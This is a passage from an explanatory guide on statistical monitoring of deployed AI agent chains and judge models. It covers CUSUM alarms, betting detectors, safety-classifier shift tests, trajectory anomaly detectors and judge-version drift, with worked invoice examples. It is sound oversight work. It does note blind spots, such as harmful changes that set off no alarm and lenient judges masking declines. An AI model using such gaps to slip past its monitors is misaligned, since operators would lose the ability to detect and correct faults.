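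A common measure for the third step is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For each value, it compares the share of recent outputs at or below that value with the share in the baseline sample, and takes the largest gap. When the cents disappear, 100% of recent prices have zero cents, compared with 1% of the baseline, so the statistic is 0.99 out of 1 when computed on the cents. It is only about 0.0005 when computed on the full prices.

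### Repeating an ordinary test

An ordinary statistical test has a fixed chance, often 5%, of reporting a difference when there is none. That is acceptable for a test run once. If the company runs a test with a 5% rate every hour on that hour's outputs, the company gets a false alarm every 20 hours on average and has a 71% chance of at least one on the first day (1 − 0.95²⁴).

Two averages describe an alarm that runs continuously: the average run length and the detection delay, which is the mean time from a real change to the alarm. If τ is when the alarm fires and ν is when the change happens, they are

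average run length = E[τ], if no change ever happens

detection delay = E[τ − ν], given that τ > ν

where E stands for the average over many repetitions. A good alarm has a long average run length and a short delay.

When each hour's test is independent, the average run length is 1 divided by the chance of a false alarm per test, so a stricter test lengthens it. Factories have long used a test that fires when a single reading is more than three standard deviations (a measure of the usual chance variation) from normal. Chance alone produces such a reading about once in 370 hours. But if the average drops by one standard deviation, the test takes an average of 44 hours to fire. It uses only one reading at a time, so ten slightly low readings in a row don't trigger it.

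### Adding up small deviations

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps the evidence from earlier hours. Suppose a judge model scores each intake record from 0 to 100. In normal running, the hourly average is 80, with a standard deviation of 2. For hour t, let dₜ be the number of standard deviations by which the average is below 80. The running total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

and the alarm fires when it passes a limit h. The allowance k takes a little off the total every hour, so that chance variation rarely builds up. The total can't fall below zero, so a long good period doesn't delay the response to a later drop. A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, recommends setting k to half the change the operator wants to detect quickly.

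The table shows an invented example with k = 0.5 and h = 5, after a change lowers the average score to about 78.

| Hour | Average score | Standard deviations below normal | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 77 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 76 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 79 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 78 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 77 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 79 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 76 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

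The alarm fires in the ninth hour, although no hour was more than two standard deviations low.

Standard tables from SAS, a statistical software company, give the averages for these settings. An alarm for drops alone has an average run length of 931 hours and detects a drop of one standard deviation after 10.4 hours. An alarm for changes in either direction keeps a second total for rises, which halves the average run length to 465 hours and leaves the delay at 10.4 hours. The next table uses the chapter's figures to compare the two-way CUSUM with the test on single readings.

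| Change in the average, in standard deviations | Hours to an alarm, single readings | Hours to an alarm, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM is much faster for small changes and slightly slower for very large ones, so operators often run both.

In the invoice chain, a drop of one standard deviation could mean a fairly serious decline. If faulty records score 40 points lower than sound ones on average, doubling the fault rate from 5% to 10% lowers the average score by 2 points. The company handles about 430 orders in the 10.4 hours before the alarm, and 43 of them are faulty instead of the 22 expected at the old rate. A CUSUM on the hourly share of flagged outputs would detect the change in about 13 hours without a judge's score, while the breaker would take eleven days with the same flags.

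After a repair, a CUSUM can detect a remaining fault sooner if its running total restarts at half the limit instead of zero. The delay in detecting a drop of one standard deviation then falls from 10.4 to 6.4 hours, while the average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 to 430 hours. The faster detection is worth the slightly higher risk of a false alarm because the repair may not have worked.

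These figures assume that the operator knows the normal average exactly. Estimating it from a short baseline sample can make false alarms much more frequent. An average estimated from 16 hours of readings is typically off by about a quarter of a standard deviation. According to the SAS tables, an error of that size cuts the average run length from 465 to 139 hours. With 100 hours of readings, the typical error is a tenth of a standard deviation.

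The figures also assume that readings are independent. If the orders that arrive at night are harder, readings will be low for several hours in a row every night, which can set off the alarm. The company could compare each hour with the same hour in the baseline sample. Xie notes that outputs in a working system often depend on earlier ones, for example because users adapt to previous replies, so a limit from a textbook table needs testing on the system's own records.

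### Thirty alarms at once

A company that doesn't know what will go wrong has good reason to track many measures. Tracking ten at each of three handoffs gives it 30 streams of readings. If the streams are independent and each averages 465 hours between false alarms (its average run length), the company will get a false alarm about every 15.5 hours. Setting alarms only for drops would double that interval to 31 hours.

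Raising the limit solves this with fairly little added delay, because the average run length grows much faster than the delay. The first three rows of the table use the SAS figures for a two-sided CUSUM, and the last row comes from a standard approximation.

| Limit | Hours between false alarms, one stream | Hours between false alarms, 30 streams | Hours to detect a change of one standard deviation |
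|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 465 | 15.5 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 1,277 | 43 | 12.4 |
| 8.4 | About 14,000 | About 470 | About 17 |

At the highest limit, the 30 streams together produce a false alarm about every 20 days. However, the alarm for a real change comes about seven hours later, after about 280 more orders, of which about 14 are faulty because of the change. If each alarm takes an hour to investigate, the higher limit saves about an hour and a half of staff time a day, so it is probably worthwhile unless missed faults are expensive.

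In practice, the monitored streams are rarely independent. A busy day may change the length, labels and scores of the outputs together, so several alarms fire at once and the company has fewer incidents to investigate than alarms. It should group alarms that fire close together and look for a shared cause.

A false alarm can also come much sooner than the average run length. Even a single stream with an average run length of 465 hours has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in any two days.

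### Betting on what has changed

Adding streams helps only if one of them measures what changes. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the alarm learns what to measure while it runs. A program bets imaginary money that outputs have changed in a particular way. It wins only if new outputs differ from the baseline in that way, and the alarm fires when the program has won enough.

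The baseline sample, which the researchers call the calibration set, consists of m outputs from before any change. For each new output, the method works as follows:

1. The bettor looks at the earlier outputs in the stream, estimates when a change may have happened, and trains a classifier to tell outputs after that point from those before it. The classifier f gives any output a number from 0 to 1, which is higher if the output looks like the later ones.
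2. The new output Xₜ arrives. The return on the bet is rₜ = f(Xₜ) minus the average of f over the calibration set.
3. The bettor's wealth becomes Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λrₜ), starting from M₀ = 0. Here λ is the fraction of its wealth that the bettor stakes, which was 0.5 in the experiments.
4. The alarm fires when the wealth reaches 1/α, a limit chosen by the operator.

Adding 1 to the old wealth gives the bettor a new dollar for every output. This allows for a change at any time, since a bettor with only one dollar might lose most of it before the change happened.

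In the pricing example, the bettor might bet that new prices are whole-dollar amounts. Its classifier then gives 1 to a whole-dollar price and 0 to any other, and the average over the calibration set is about 0.01. Each whole-dollar price brings a return of 0.99, which multiplies the wealth by about 1.5. A bettor that starts from nothing reaches a limit of 500 after 13 such prices. If nothing has changed, the bettor loses a little on 99 prices in 100 and gains enough on the other to make the average return zero.

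An average return of zero also limits false alarms, because the bettor can't expect to end up with more money than it has received, whatever strategy it uses. It receives one dollar per output, and its wealth is at least 1/α when the alarm fires, so the average number of outputs before a false alarm must be at least 1/α. A limit of 500 therefore gives an average run length of at least 500 outputs.

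That guarantee is exact only if the bettor knows the true average of f on unchanged outputs. A calibration set gives an estimate of that average, and Zhou and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows. In simulations, 30 examples kept the average run length at or above its target, but with 10 examples it fell short at the highest target, 10,000 outputs. The bettor must also choose its classifier before it sees the new output and without using the calibration set. Otherwise it could fit its guess to chance patterns and win money when nothing had changed.

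The researchers tested bettors that used embeddings and bettors that used questions proposed by a language model, GPT-4.1-mini. The model looked for topics that had become more or less common and turned them into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions a restaurant's atmosphere. A combined version averaged the wealth of one bettor of each kind. The alarms used for comparison relied on measures fixed in advance.

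On restaurant reviews, the researchers raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52% to 88%. The question bettor detected the change faster than every other alarm except one that was given the true direction of the change, which was only slightly faster. A fixed alarm based on a written description of the change was surprisingly slow, so knowing what will change is evidently not enough if the description doesn't translate well into an embedding.

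One test on bird photographs raised the share of birds with yellow bills from 17% to 64%, and another raised the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The combined bettor and the question bettor were the two fastest in both tests.

The third dataset came from a hospital system at the University of California, San Francisco, where an AI tool drafts clinical notes and doctors edit them. The vendor updated the tool's model on 25 February 2026 without disclosing what had changed. The researchers monitored the doctors' edits to one section of the notes in the rheumatology department, using 300 notes from the 60 days before the update and 190 from the 60 days after. All the bettors detected the update much faster than the fixed alarms did, with the combined and embedding bettors fastest, probably because the update had changed the whole structure of the drafts.

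The question bettor was slower there, but it gave the hospital's staff a better idea of what had happened. In one run, the share of notes from which doctors had removed unnecessary or redundant content fell from 91% to 68%. The alarm had detected a real improvement in the drafts, which many of the doctors also reported.

The results are good evidence that an alarm can learn what to measure, though the size of its advantage over fixed alarms is less certain. The fixed alarms used a different statistical procedure, which may explain some of that advantage. The researchers also introduced the changes in the reviews and photographs deliberately, and most of these changes were large.

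The method also has practical drawbacks. The bettor needs some outputs before it can guess sensibly, so it placed no bets on the first 30 outputs, or the first 75 for clinical notes. The question bettor cost a median of $2.26 per stream on the reviews and $13.59 on the clinical notes, where a stream had at most 250 notes. That is at least 5 cents a note, so checking 1,000 jobs a day at that rate would cost more than $50 a day. The embedding bettor avoids the language-model calls, so it would be cheaper to start with. If a provider silently changes the model that answers the questions, the answers may shift and cause a false alarm.

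E-valuator also accumulates evidence against a limit, but it tests a single run and not a stream of outputs.

### A test on safety classifiers

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested a simpler alarm on many more streams. A safety classifier scores how likely a text is to be harmful, so its scores resemble those of a judge model at a gate. The alarm used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Leong set the limit by running the alarm on 50 streams with no change and choosing a value that only about 3% of them exceeded.

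Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts of another kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known attempts to bypass a model's safety training. The tests covered four classifiers and five kinds of change. Each stream also had a control stream with no change. Leong counted a detection only if the alarm fired after the change and did not fire on the control stream.

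By this standard, the alarm succeeded on 694 of the 800 streams (86.8%). It eventually fired on all 800, so none of the 106 failures was a missed change. The alarm fired before the change in 68 of them and on the control stream in 45, with 7 counted in both groups. With the shorter window, the average delay was about 40 outputs, but it ranged from 24 to 94 depending on the classifier and the change, so a company can't assume that one alarm will be equally fast for every agent.

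The false-alarm rate on the control streams was between 2.0% and 9.5%, depending on the classifier. Each control stream had only 500 outputs, so at 1,000 outputs a day, a rate of 9.5% would mean a false alarm at least every five days or so. False alarms would probably be more frequent than that, because the alarm was off for the first 200 or 400 outputs of each stream. The control streams also shared prompts with the streams used to set the limit, so the rates on new prompts could be higher.

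The detection rate was high partly because the task was easy. The baseline prompts were harmless and most of the later ones were harmful, a difference a safety classifier should detect. All the prompts also changed at once, whereas a fault in the invoice chain might affect only orders from one web form.

Leong simulated smaller changes by mixing unusual scores into an ordinary stream. The window test needed about 20% of the scores to be unusual before it detected 80% of the changes. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 outputs. When 12% were unusual, CUSUM detected every change, after 88 outputs on average. The window test detected 55% of them, after 1,421 outputs. The scores came from a bell-shaped curve, which suits CUSUM, rather than from real text, but the result agrees with the standard tables.

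### What belongs in the baseline sample

The baseline sample affected Leong's results at least as much as the choice of test. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the window test's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm limit using the mixed prompts brought it down to 2.6%. A company should therefore include every normal kind of order in the baseline, including the weekly batch from a large customer. CUSUM gave false alarms on every stream in one run on the mixed prompts, but its false-alarm rate stayed near 6% in another, and Leong could not explain the difference.

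Detection also depends on the size of the baseline. When 30% of the scores came from changed prompts, the window test detected 4 of 10 changes with a baseline of 100 scores and all 10 with a baseline of 500. An earlier version of the study found that a betting test was better at detecting weak changes, but the betting test had used the larger baseline. When both tests used the same 500 scores, the window test detected abrupt changes faster, after an average of 27.5 outputs compared with 35.7 for the betting test. This suggests that betting alone gives no advantage when the operator already has the right number to track. The betting test tracked one fixed number, so the result isn't evidence against a betting test that learns what to measure.

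A baseline can also go out of date. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated agents that kept learning from one another, and used embeddings of their answers to compute one number for the whole system. An alarm with a fixed baseline kept firing as the agents learned. One with a rolling baseline, built from the most recent readings, avoided most of these false alarms. But a rolling baseline, like a gate threshold that adjusts itself, soon absorbs a lasting change, even if the alarm uses CUSUM. In the invoice chain, it would be safer to keep a fixed baseline and replace it only after somebody has approved a change.

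### Finding unusual runs

An alarm can also compare each whole run with a baseline of earlier runs. To test this, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, collected 4,725 runs of a stock-market assistant with 3 agents (the paper's headline figure of 4,275 seems to swap two digits) and 894 runs of a research-writing assistant with 9. They described each run by 16 features, including the number of steps, the tools used, the time taken and the amount of text.

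The best detector, XGBoost, was trained on runs that people had labelled as normal or anomalous. It classified 98% of the stock-market runs and 95% of the research runs correctly. SVDD, which was trained only on normal runs by fitting a boundary around them, classified 96% and 90% correctly. A method that used no labels classified 85% and 83% correctly.

The table converts the results for the two best detectors into catch rates and false-alarm rates.

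| System | Detector | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | XGBoost | 97% | 0.4% |
| Stock market | SVDD | 96% | 3% |
| Research writing | XGBoost | 99% | 12% |
| Research writing | SVDD | 98% | 24% |

Nearly two-thirds of the runs were anomalous. If only 5% of 1,000 daily runs were anomalous, SVDD would flag 49 of those 50 runs and about 233 of the 950 normal ones, assuming the same rates as on research writing. The false-alarm rates for research writing are uncertain because they come from only 49 normal runs.

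The labels are a bigger problem. Pathak and colleagues called a run anomalous if it left the path that experts expected, used any agent or tool more than once, or recorded an error. They didn't check whether the answer was right. Their list of silent failures includes missing details in the final answer, but they didn't label these. The most useful features were the numbers of tools and steps, as expected when repeated calls count as anomalies by definition. A fixed rule could count repeated calls directly. Most of the anomalies that the detectors missed were short runs that took a wrong path without repeating a step or causing an error.

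These features would be even less useful in the invoice chain, where every order passes through the same four agents. A run that bills 12 filters instead of 120 follows the same path as a correct run and takes about the same time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* makes a similar point about omissions, which barely change the shape of a run because they look like ordinary text and tool use.

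Even a detector with many false alarms can supply readings for a distribution-shift alarm, because its usual false alarms become part of the baseline. At its research-writing rates, SVDD flags about 28% of runs in normal operation. If the share of anomalous runs doubled from 5% to 10%, the flagged share would rise to about 32%, an increase of roughly half a standard deviation of the hourly figure. CUSUM would detect that increase in about a day and a half, without anyone reviewing the individual flags.

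## Telling a harmful change from a harmless one

When an alarm fires, the outputs have probably changed, but they may be no worse. Suppose the company in the invoice example wins a hotel group as a customer. The hotels write longer emails, order larger quantities and need different filters, so quantities, prices, text lengths and embeddings all move away from the baseline sample. Every alarm fires, although the agents handle the new orders correctly.

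A harmful change can also set off no alarm. If the intake agent starts swapping two equally popular filters, every customer who wanted one gets the other. But each filter still appears in the records as often as before, the prices are right for the recorded filters, and the wording is the same.

A change in the outputs is neither sufficient nor necessary for harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that alarms that work without correct answers can go off when a shift does no damage. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, proves that no monitor using only the model's features, the numbers that describe each input, can fire on every harmful shift and no harmless ones. In one experiment, a line separates two classes of points. Rotating the line makes the model's answers wrong, but sliding the points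 along it does not. The paper's detector did not fire on small slides but did fire on larger ones, which were just as harmless.

### Alarms with different blind spots

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested alarms on two small language models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. The models chose from a fixed list of options, such as the topic of a news article or the purpose of a customer's message. Each test stream had 200 ordinary items followed by 200 items with some kind of change.

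One alarm ran a CUSUM, a running total of small deviations, on the estimated risk that each decision was wrong. The estimate came from signals such as the model's uncertainty. Another counted the times the model chose each label in a window of 50 decisions and compared the counts with the usual frequencies. The table shows how often each alarm fired when all the later items had changed, with the smaller model's figure first.

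| Change | CUSUM on estimated risk | Test on predicted labels |
|---|---|---|
| New subject area | 99% / 97% | 97% / 94% |
| Many requests outside the listed options | 100% / 98% | 94% / 98% |
| Same classes in different proportions | 0% / 0% | 95% / 99% |
| Altered lists of options | 36% / 20% | 70% / 64% |
| None (false alarms) | 7% / 3% | 6% / 10% |

The CUSUM missed the change in proportions because each item still looked ordinary and the model's confidence hadn't changed. The label test needed about 36 decisions to detect it. The researchers used simulation to set limits that would keep each alarm's false alarm rate to 5%, but the observed rates ran from 3% to 10%, so the simulation evidently underestimated the false alarm rate somewhat.

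According to Saeed and colleagues, the change in proportions didn't reduce accuracy. If so, the CUSUM was correct not to raise an alarm, and the label test raised one over a harmless change. The evidence that accuracy didn't fall is better for the smaller model. The larger model got 87.4% of news articles right when the proportions were most uneven, compared with 91.4% on the ordinary mixture of four tasks. That comparison mixes easy and hard tasks, so it can't establish whether the new proportions did any harm.

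Running both alarms covers more kinds of change, but somebody still has to interpret the alarms. If an agent labels twice as many orders "urgent" as usual, more customers may be in a hurry, or the agent may be mislabeling orders.

### Estimating the error rate from a few human labels

A company can avoid much of this ambiguity by monitoring the error rate, but that requires knowing the right answers, which often arrive late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives the examples of fraud, which may be confirmed only by a later chargeback, and loan default, which may come months after the decision to lend. In the invoice chain, a customer might take weeks to complain. A person can compare an order with its intake record in two minutes, but checking all 1,000 daily orders would take 33 hours.

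Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many made by a model. In its simplest form, their estimate is

error rate = model's rate on unchecked items + (people's rate − model's rate on checked items)

Suppose staff check 600 random orders in a month and find 5% faulty, while a judge model marks 8% of the same orders as faulty. If the judge marks 9% of the other orders as faulty, subtracting the 3-point difference gives an estimate of 6%. A poor judge makes this estimate noisier but doesn't bias it, provided the checked orders are a random sample. If staff check only the orders that a gate has flagged, the correction will be wrong.

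The method estimates the average error rate since monitoring began and compares it with a limit, which is the error rate in normal conditions plus a tolerance. It raises an alarm only when the average exceeds the limit by more than chance variation in the two estimates could plausibly explain. The operator caps the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the cap holds however long the monitor runs and however bad the model's labels are. An alarm tuned to an average run length has no such cap, because it will eventually fire by chance if it runs long enough. The main experiments used a fairly loose cap of 25%, and a stricter one would make the alarm slower.

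In one experiment, the researchers monitored a small language model as it answered questions. Each step had one question with a human label and 15 with only model-made labels, and harder questions began at step 200. The true average error rate passed its limit at step 280, but the alarm fired near step 500, about 220 steps and 3,500 questions later. With the human labels alone, it fired near step 530, so the model-made labels gave a modest gain of about 30 steps. With GPT-4.1, a better labelling model, the alarm fired at about step 450 on average.

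Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose the invoice chain's fault rate jumps from 5% to 15%, and the limit is 7%. Even if the company knows every right answer, the average takes 10 days to pass the limit after 40 good days, and three months after a good year. The company could restart the average every month, but each restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. A CUSUM on the human labels avoids the delay caused by a long good history, because its total can't fall below zero.

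### Declines that users noticed first

In Paul and Nandy's re-indexing incident, users got fluent but wrong answers for nine days. An alarm on the similarity between queries and retrieved documents would have fired almost at once, while one on the style of the answers might never have fired.

Even so, the fall in similarity from 0.78 to 0.41 doesn't prove that the answers were worse. Different embedding models typically produce different similarity scores, so the average could also have fallen if the company had correctly switched both the documents and the queries to the new model. Reading the retrieved documents would have quickly shown whether the change was harmful. In the incident with the rebuilt index, about 40% of the retrieved documents were irrelevant, so a person who read ten at random would have had a 99% chance of finding at least one irrelevant document.

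Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes a harder case from that August, when three overlapping faults affected the company's Claude models. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but this reached 16% in the worst hour, after a routine change in how the system distributed traffic. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third sometimes removed the most likely next token from the model's choices.

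Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also says that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and that early complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation. An average over all requests would have been a weak signal too. Suppose, for illustration, that the misrouted answers scored 20 points lower. The overall average would have fallen by only 0.16 points at the start, while a separate average for each group of servers would have shown the full 20-point gap. These separate averages would also have reflected what some users experienced, because later requests in a conversation tended to go to the same wrong server.

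Anthropic's remedies match the faults fairly well. It added a test for unexpected characters, which a fixed rule can detect, and committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the live system.

Some of the same problems recurred in 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April, covers three changes to its coding agent. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn. The third told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. That instruction passed several weeks of testing, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop. As in 2025, users' reports led to the investigation.

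Anthropic lowered the reasoning setting deliberately, because its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which it considered a good trade. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change after about a month. An alarm on the amount of reasoning would have fired, but the engineers could reasonably have dismissed it as expected. Whether a change is harmful sometimes depends on what users want, which output statistics don't measure.

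A useful statistic did exist, though. InfoQ (2026) reports on Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, which found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. An alarm could track this change without a set of correct answers to check against. But it is much easier to pick the right statistic after complaints have arrived, and Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

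### Faults in the baseline

A baseline sample can contain faults. If the intake agent was already getting every order from one web form wrong when the company collected the sample, the alarm treats those errors as normal and might even fire when somebody fixes them.

People should therefore check part of the baseline by hand. If they check 200 random outputs and find no faults, the fault rate is probably below 1.5%. But a fault that affects one order in 200 has a 37% chance of not appearing in such a sample, so it makes sense to check some orders of each kind.

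Sampling outputs can't reveal some faults. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token. This also happened to hide a deeper bug, which emerged when engineers removed the workaround in August 2025. Until then, a sample of outputs could have looked healthy. A software change is a good reason to recheck quality, even if the old baseline was sound.

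Updating the baseline creates a different risk, that the alarm will miss a slow rise in faults. Suppose the invoice chain's fault rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, and each month the company replaces the baseline with the latest month's outputs. With the gate used earlier (an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate), the share of flagged outputs rises by about 0.3 points a month. That is 1.4 times the usual chance variation between two months, so the alarm would usually miss it. After a year, the fault rate has doubled to about 10%, and the flagged share is 3.9 points above the original baseline, a rise that an alarm still using that baseline would easily detect.

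The company can still update the baseline when its customers change, but it should keep the original and compare new outputs with both the original and the updated version. Before approving an update, someone should check a random sample of the new outputs for faults.

### A judge that changes under the gate

If a judge model supplies the scores, an update to the judge can set off the alarm even when the agents haven't changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that old and new versions of several judges gave the same research proposals. On 48 test proposals, GPT-5.5 gave lower scores than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations of the individual scores. The invoice chain handles about 42 orders an hour, and an hourly average varies much less than a single score, so a shift of this size would be about 2.9 standard deviations of the hourly average. The CUSUM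 described earlier would fire in about three hours.

A more lenient judge could do more damage, because its higher scores might cancel out a real decline. One update to the open model Qwen raised scores by about 0.3 standard deviations. In the invoice chain, that would be more than enough to hide a doubling of the fault rate.

The worst update was to Mistral Small. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. A gate using that score would accept or reject nearly every proposal, depending on whether the score was above or below the threshold.

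Zhang and Yang recommend a test of about 200 calls on saved examples before a new judge goes into use. It leads to one of three responses:

- If more than half of the scores are identical, or the judge barely separates good examples from bad, don't use it.
- If the ranking has changed by more than it does when the same judge scores the examples twice, rescore the old outputs or keep the old judge.
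- If only the general level has moved, adjust the scores.

Many decisions may still differ after adjustment. The two GPT versions put 33% of proposals on different sides of the cut-off before adjustment and 19% after. The rule's limits are also provisional, because the researchers set them after seeing some of their data.

That test works only if the company knows about the update. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a method for silent changes. The company saves a fixed set of outputs with human scores, called anchors, and has the current judge rescore one of them at regular intervals. A second alarm tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Since the anchors never change, a lasting change in this gap must come from the judge. The method attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm fires before the main alarm or soon after it, and to the system if only the main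 alarm fires.

The method used 200 anchors and rescored one after every five items. It detected a real switch of judge from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. It never attributed that change to the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the main alarm fired only when scores fell.

A harder test used a stricter scoring prompt. On the first dataset, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs when it waited up to 300 items for the anchor alarm. The number of anchors also mattered. In another test, with an artificially stricter judge, rescoring 50 anchors once every 20 items was too slow, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

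In the invoice chain, rescoring one anchor for every five orders would add 200 judge calls a day for less than $2, a small price for avoiding a needless rollback. However, if the judge and the agents change together, the method flags only the judge's change, so after restoring the old judge, the company should use it to rescore recent outputs.

### Inspecting a sample or stopping the chain

An alarm should trip the breaker automatically when the measurement is clear evidence of a fault, such as every price being zero, or when even a short delay could cause serious, irreversible damage. For most other changes, the alarm should prompt someone to inspect a sample first.

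In the invoice chain, a person can check 30 recent orders in an hour. Suppose the company trips the breaker if at least 5 of them are faulty. The breaker then trips less than 2% of the time if the fault rate is still 5%, and more than 99% of the time if it has risen to 40%. About 42 more orders go through during the inspection, and at the higher fault rate the gate misses about three faulty ones. The company can avoid even those losses by letting the agents continue while it holds the charges for an hour.

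A small sample is much less useful for detecting a small decline. If the fault rate has doubled to 10%, the 30 orders contain five or more faults only 18% of the time. Distinguishing 10% from 5% reasonably well takes about 150 orders, or five hours of checking. The company can usually wait that long, because the gate would let through only about two extra faulty orders in that time.

Automatic responses have mixed results even when they are milder than a full stop. Saeed and colleagues built a system that, after an alarm, answers only when its estimated risk is especially low and leaves the rest to people. They compared it with a system that used a fixed threshold and a slightly different risk score. On knowledge questions with the smaller model, more than 10% of the answers were wrong in 44% of streams, compared with 98% of streams for the fixed-threshold system. With the larger model, the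 figures were 84% and 100%.

On one set of customer requests, however, that share rose from 20% to 38% with the smaller model. The system answered 5% of the requests instead of 14%, and the answers it gave were no safer. The response also reduced the number of answers when the change was harmless. On news articles in moderately uneven proportions, the smaller model answered 76% instead of 87%, although its errors had already been within the target in every stream.

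For systems that need fast responses, Paul and Nandy recommend gates that log problems and alert staff without holding up the work, with blocking gates only for high-stakes outputs. The gates in their test added a median of 0.12 seconds per request. Harmless changes are a good reason for alarms to work this way too, even where speed doesn't matter. If the hotel group's first orders tripped the breaker, the company would stop serving a new customer whose orders it was handling correctly. Once a sample confirms that the work is sound, the company can give the hotels a separate baseline, so that their orders don't hide a fault in everyone else's.
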